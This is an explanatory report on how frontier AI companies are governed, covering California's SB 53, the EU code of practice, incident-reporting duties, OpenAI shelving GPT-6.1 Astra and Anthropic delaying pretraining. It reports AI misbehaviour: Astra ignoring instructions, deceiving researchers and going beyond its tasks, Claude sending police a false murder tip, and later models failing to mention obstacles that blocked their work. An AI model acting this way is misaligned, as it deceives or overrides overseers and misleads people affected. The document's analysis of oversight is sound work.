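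California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out, and how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The law does not require a board vote or name the person who must decide. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation, which is a small sum for companies of this size.

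The law requires companies to give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report concerns. Companies must normally tell their officers and directors about these reports every quarter.

A company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that California enforces under SB 53. Anthropic's compliance framework for that law is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law. Similarly, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and left practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework.

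Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and this leads to death or injury
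- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last kind comes closest to the action-level question because it does not require anyone to be hurt, but it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not have qualified either, since it hurt nobody and deceived the police rather than Anthropic.

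### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The code's safety chapter is more specific than SB 53 about who does what, and it resembles the three lines model. A company can satisfy it by assigning oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and by making executives such as the head of research responsible for managing the risks. Another executive supports and monitors this work, and must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk. Someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the arrangements are adequate.

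Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions on models and also oversees the policy that governs them, much like a chief risk officer who sits on a bank's loan committee. This puts the officer in a difficult position, which Anthropic partly addresses by letting staff take complaints about the officer to a board member.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

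| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Where the information is reasonably available, the cause analysis should cover what the model produced, what inputs it received and which safeguards failed. An investigator could use these details to judge a particular action, which DORA's five categories of root cause don't allow. As with DORA, though, these requirements apply only after an incident has done serious damage.

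### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A Reuters story of the same day, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, attributes the explanation to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, who said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

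The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which would have made it more valuable to customers but also more dangerous if it strayed from its task.

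OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who made the final decision or whether the board's committee voted. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group probably made a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership accepted. The committee might only have received a report.

It is also unclear which rule the model failed. The 2025 version of the framework ties releases mainly to dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A habit of deceiving researchers is a different kind of problem, so OpenAI may have applied an unpublished standard. The decision looks right on the reported evidence. But if the standard is unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI applies it to the next model, when commercial pressure may be greater.

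### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, so this decision came much earlier in a model's development than OpenAI's. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to work such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

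*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation of models. No failed test or incident prompted the delay. The passage does not specify the standard or mention the board or the trust. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require either of them to approve the delay, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can delay a model themselves.

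The policy probably did not require the delay either. It commits Anthropic to hold back only in limited cases, for example when the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it sees fit, and managers can end such a pause at their own discretion. Mowshowitz had read the October share filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, so the company did more in November than its investors might have expected.

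Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both views can be correct, because a company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that hardly slows the whole field.

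### Criticism from departing staff

Some safety staff at these companies have left because they did not trust the controls. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company announced its Safety and Security Committee later that month.

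The complaints resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

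By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If many did, the companies would lose some of the people most likely to report a problem from inside.

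Amodei has conceded part of the criticism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's.

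Karpf (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that an industry racing for customers and investors should not police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for it to slow down.

OpenAI's reply to Robinson looks stronger after GPT-6.1 Astra, since the company gave up a planned release. Anthropic also made a sacrifice by delaying. But both cases depended on managers willing to hold back, and the critics worry about a time when managers are not. Amodei now proposes legislation covering audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development, so the dispute is partly about how much to trust the companies until such a law exists. Embedded evaluators could help settle the factual part of the dispute if they can publish what they find.

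### Rules on single actions

A company that releases a model accepts that the model will take millions of actions that no one at the company will review. AI companies use other rules for those actions.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, describes a change meant to prevent new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The rule covers a class of requests, so a person or system must still decide whether each request falls under it. It does not seem to cover a student who asks how an old cipher works, but it probably covers a researcher who wants to test a new attack on a bank's encryption, even if the bank agreed to the test.

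Permission settings bring oversight closer to individual actions. In coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, users can choose which actions the agent may take freely and which need their approval. A programmer might let the agent edit files in one folder but require approval before it installs software or sends anything over the internet.

The customer therefore approves each action, but may know nothing about the model's Risk Report and can switch off many of the checkpoints to save time. An AI company's board has little role in deciding whether an agent should delete a particular database, although the company chooses the default settings, which most users probably keep.

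Tests of whether a model stays within its authorised task connect the two levels. Testers give the model a task with limits and count how often it oversteps them. OpenAI's November announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI released the models anyway, with added instructions in Codex that reduce these omissions.

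OpenAI's decision to release the models may well have been reasonable, but it accepted a rate of improper actions without approving any particular one, as a board does when it accepts a few wrong payments a year.
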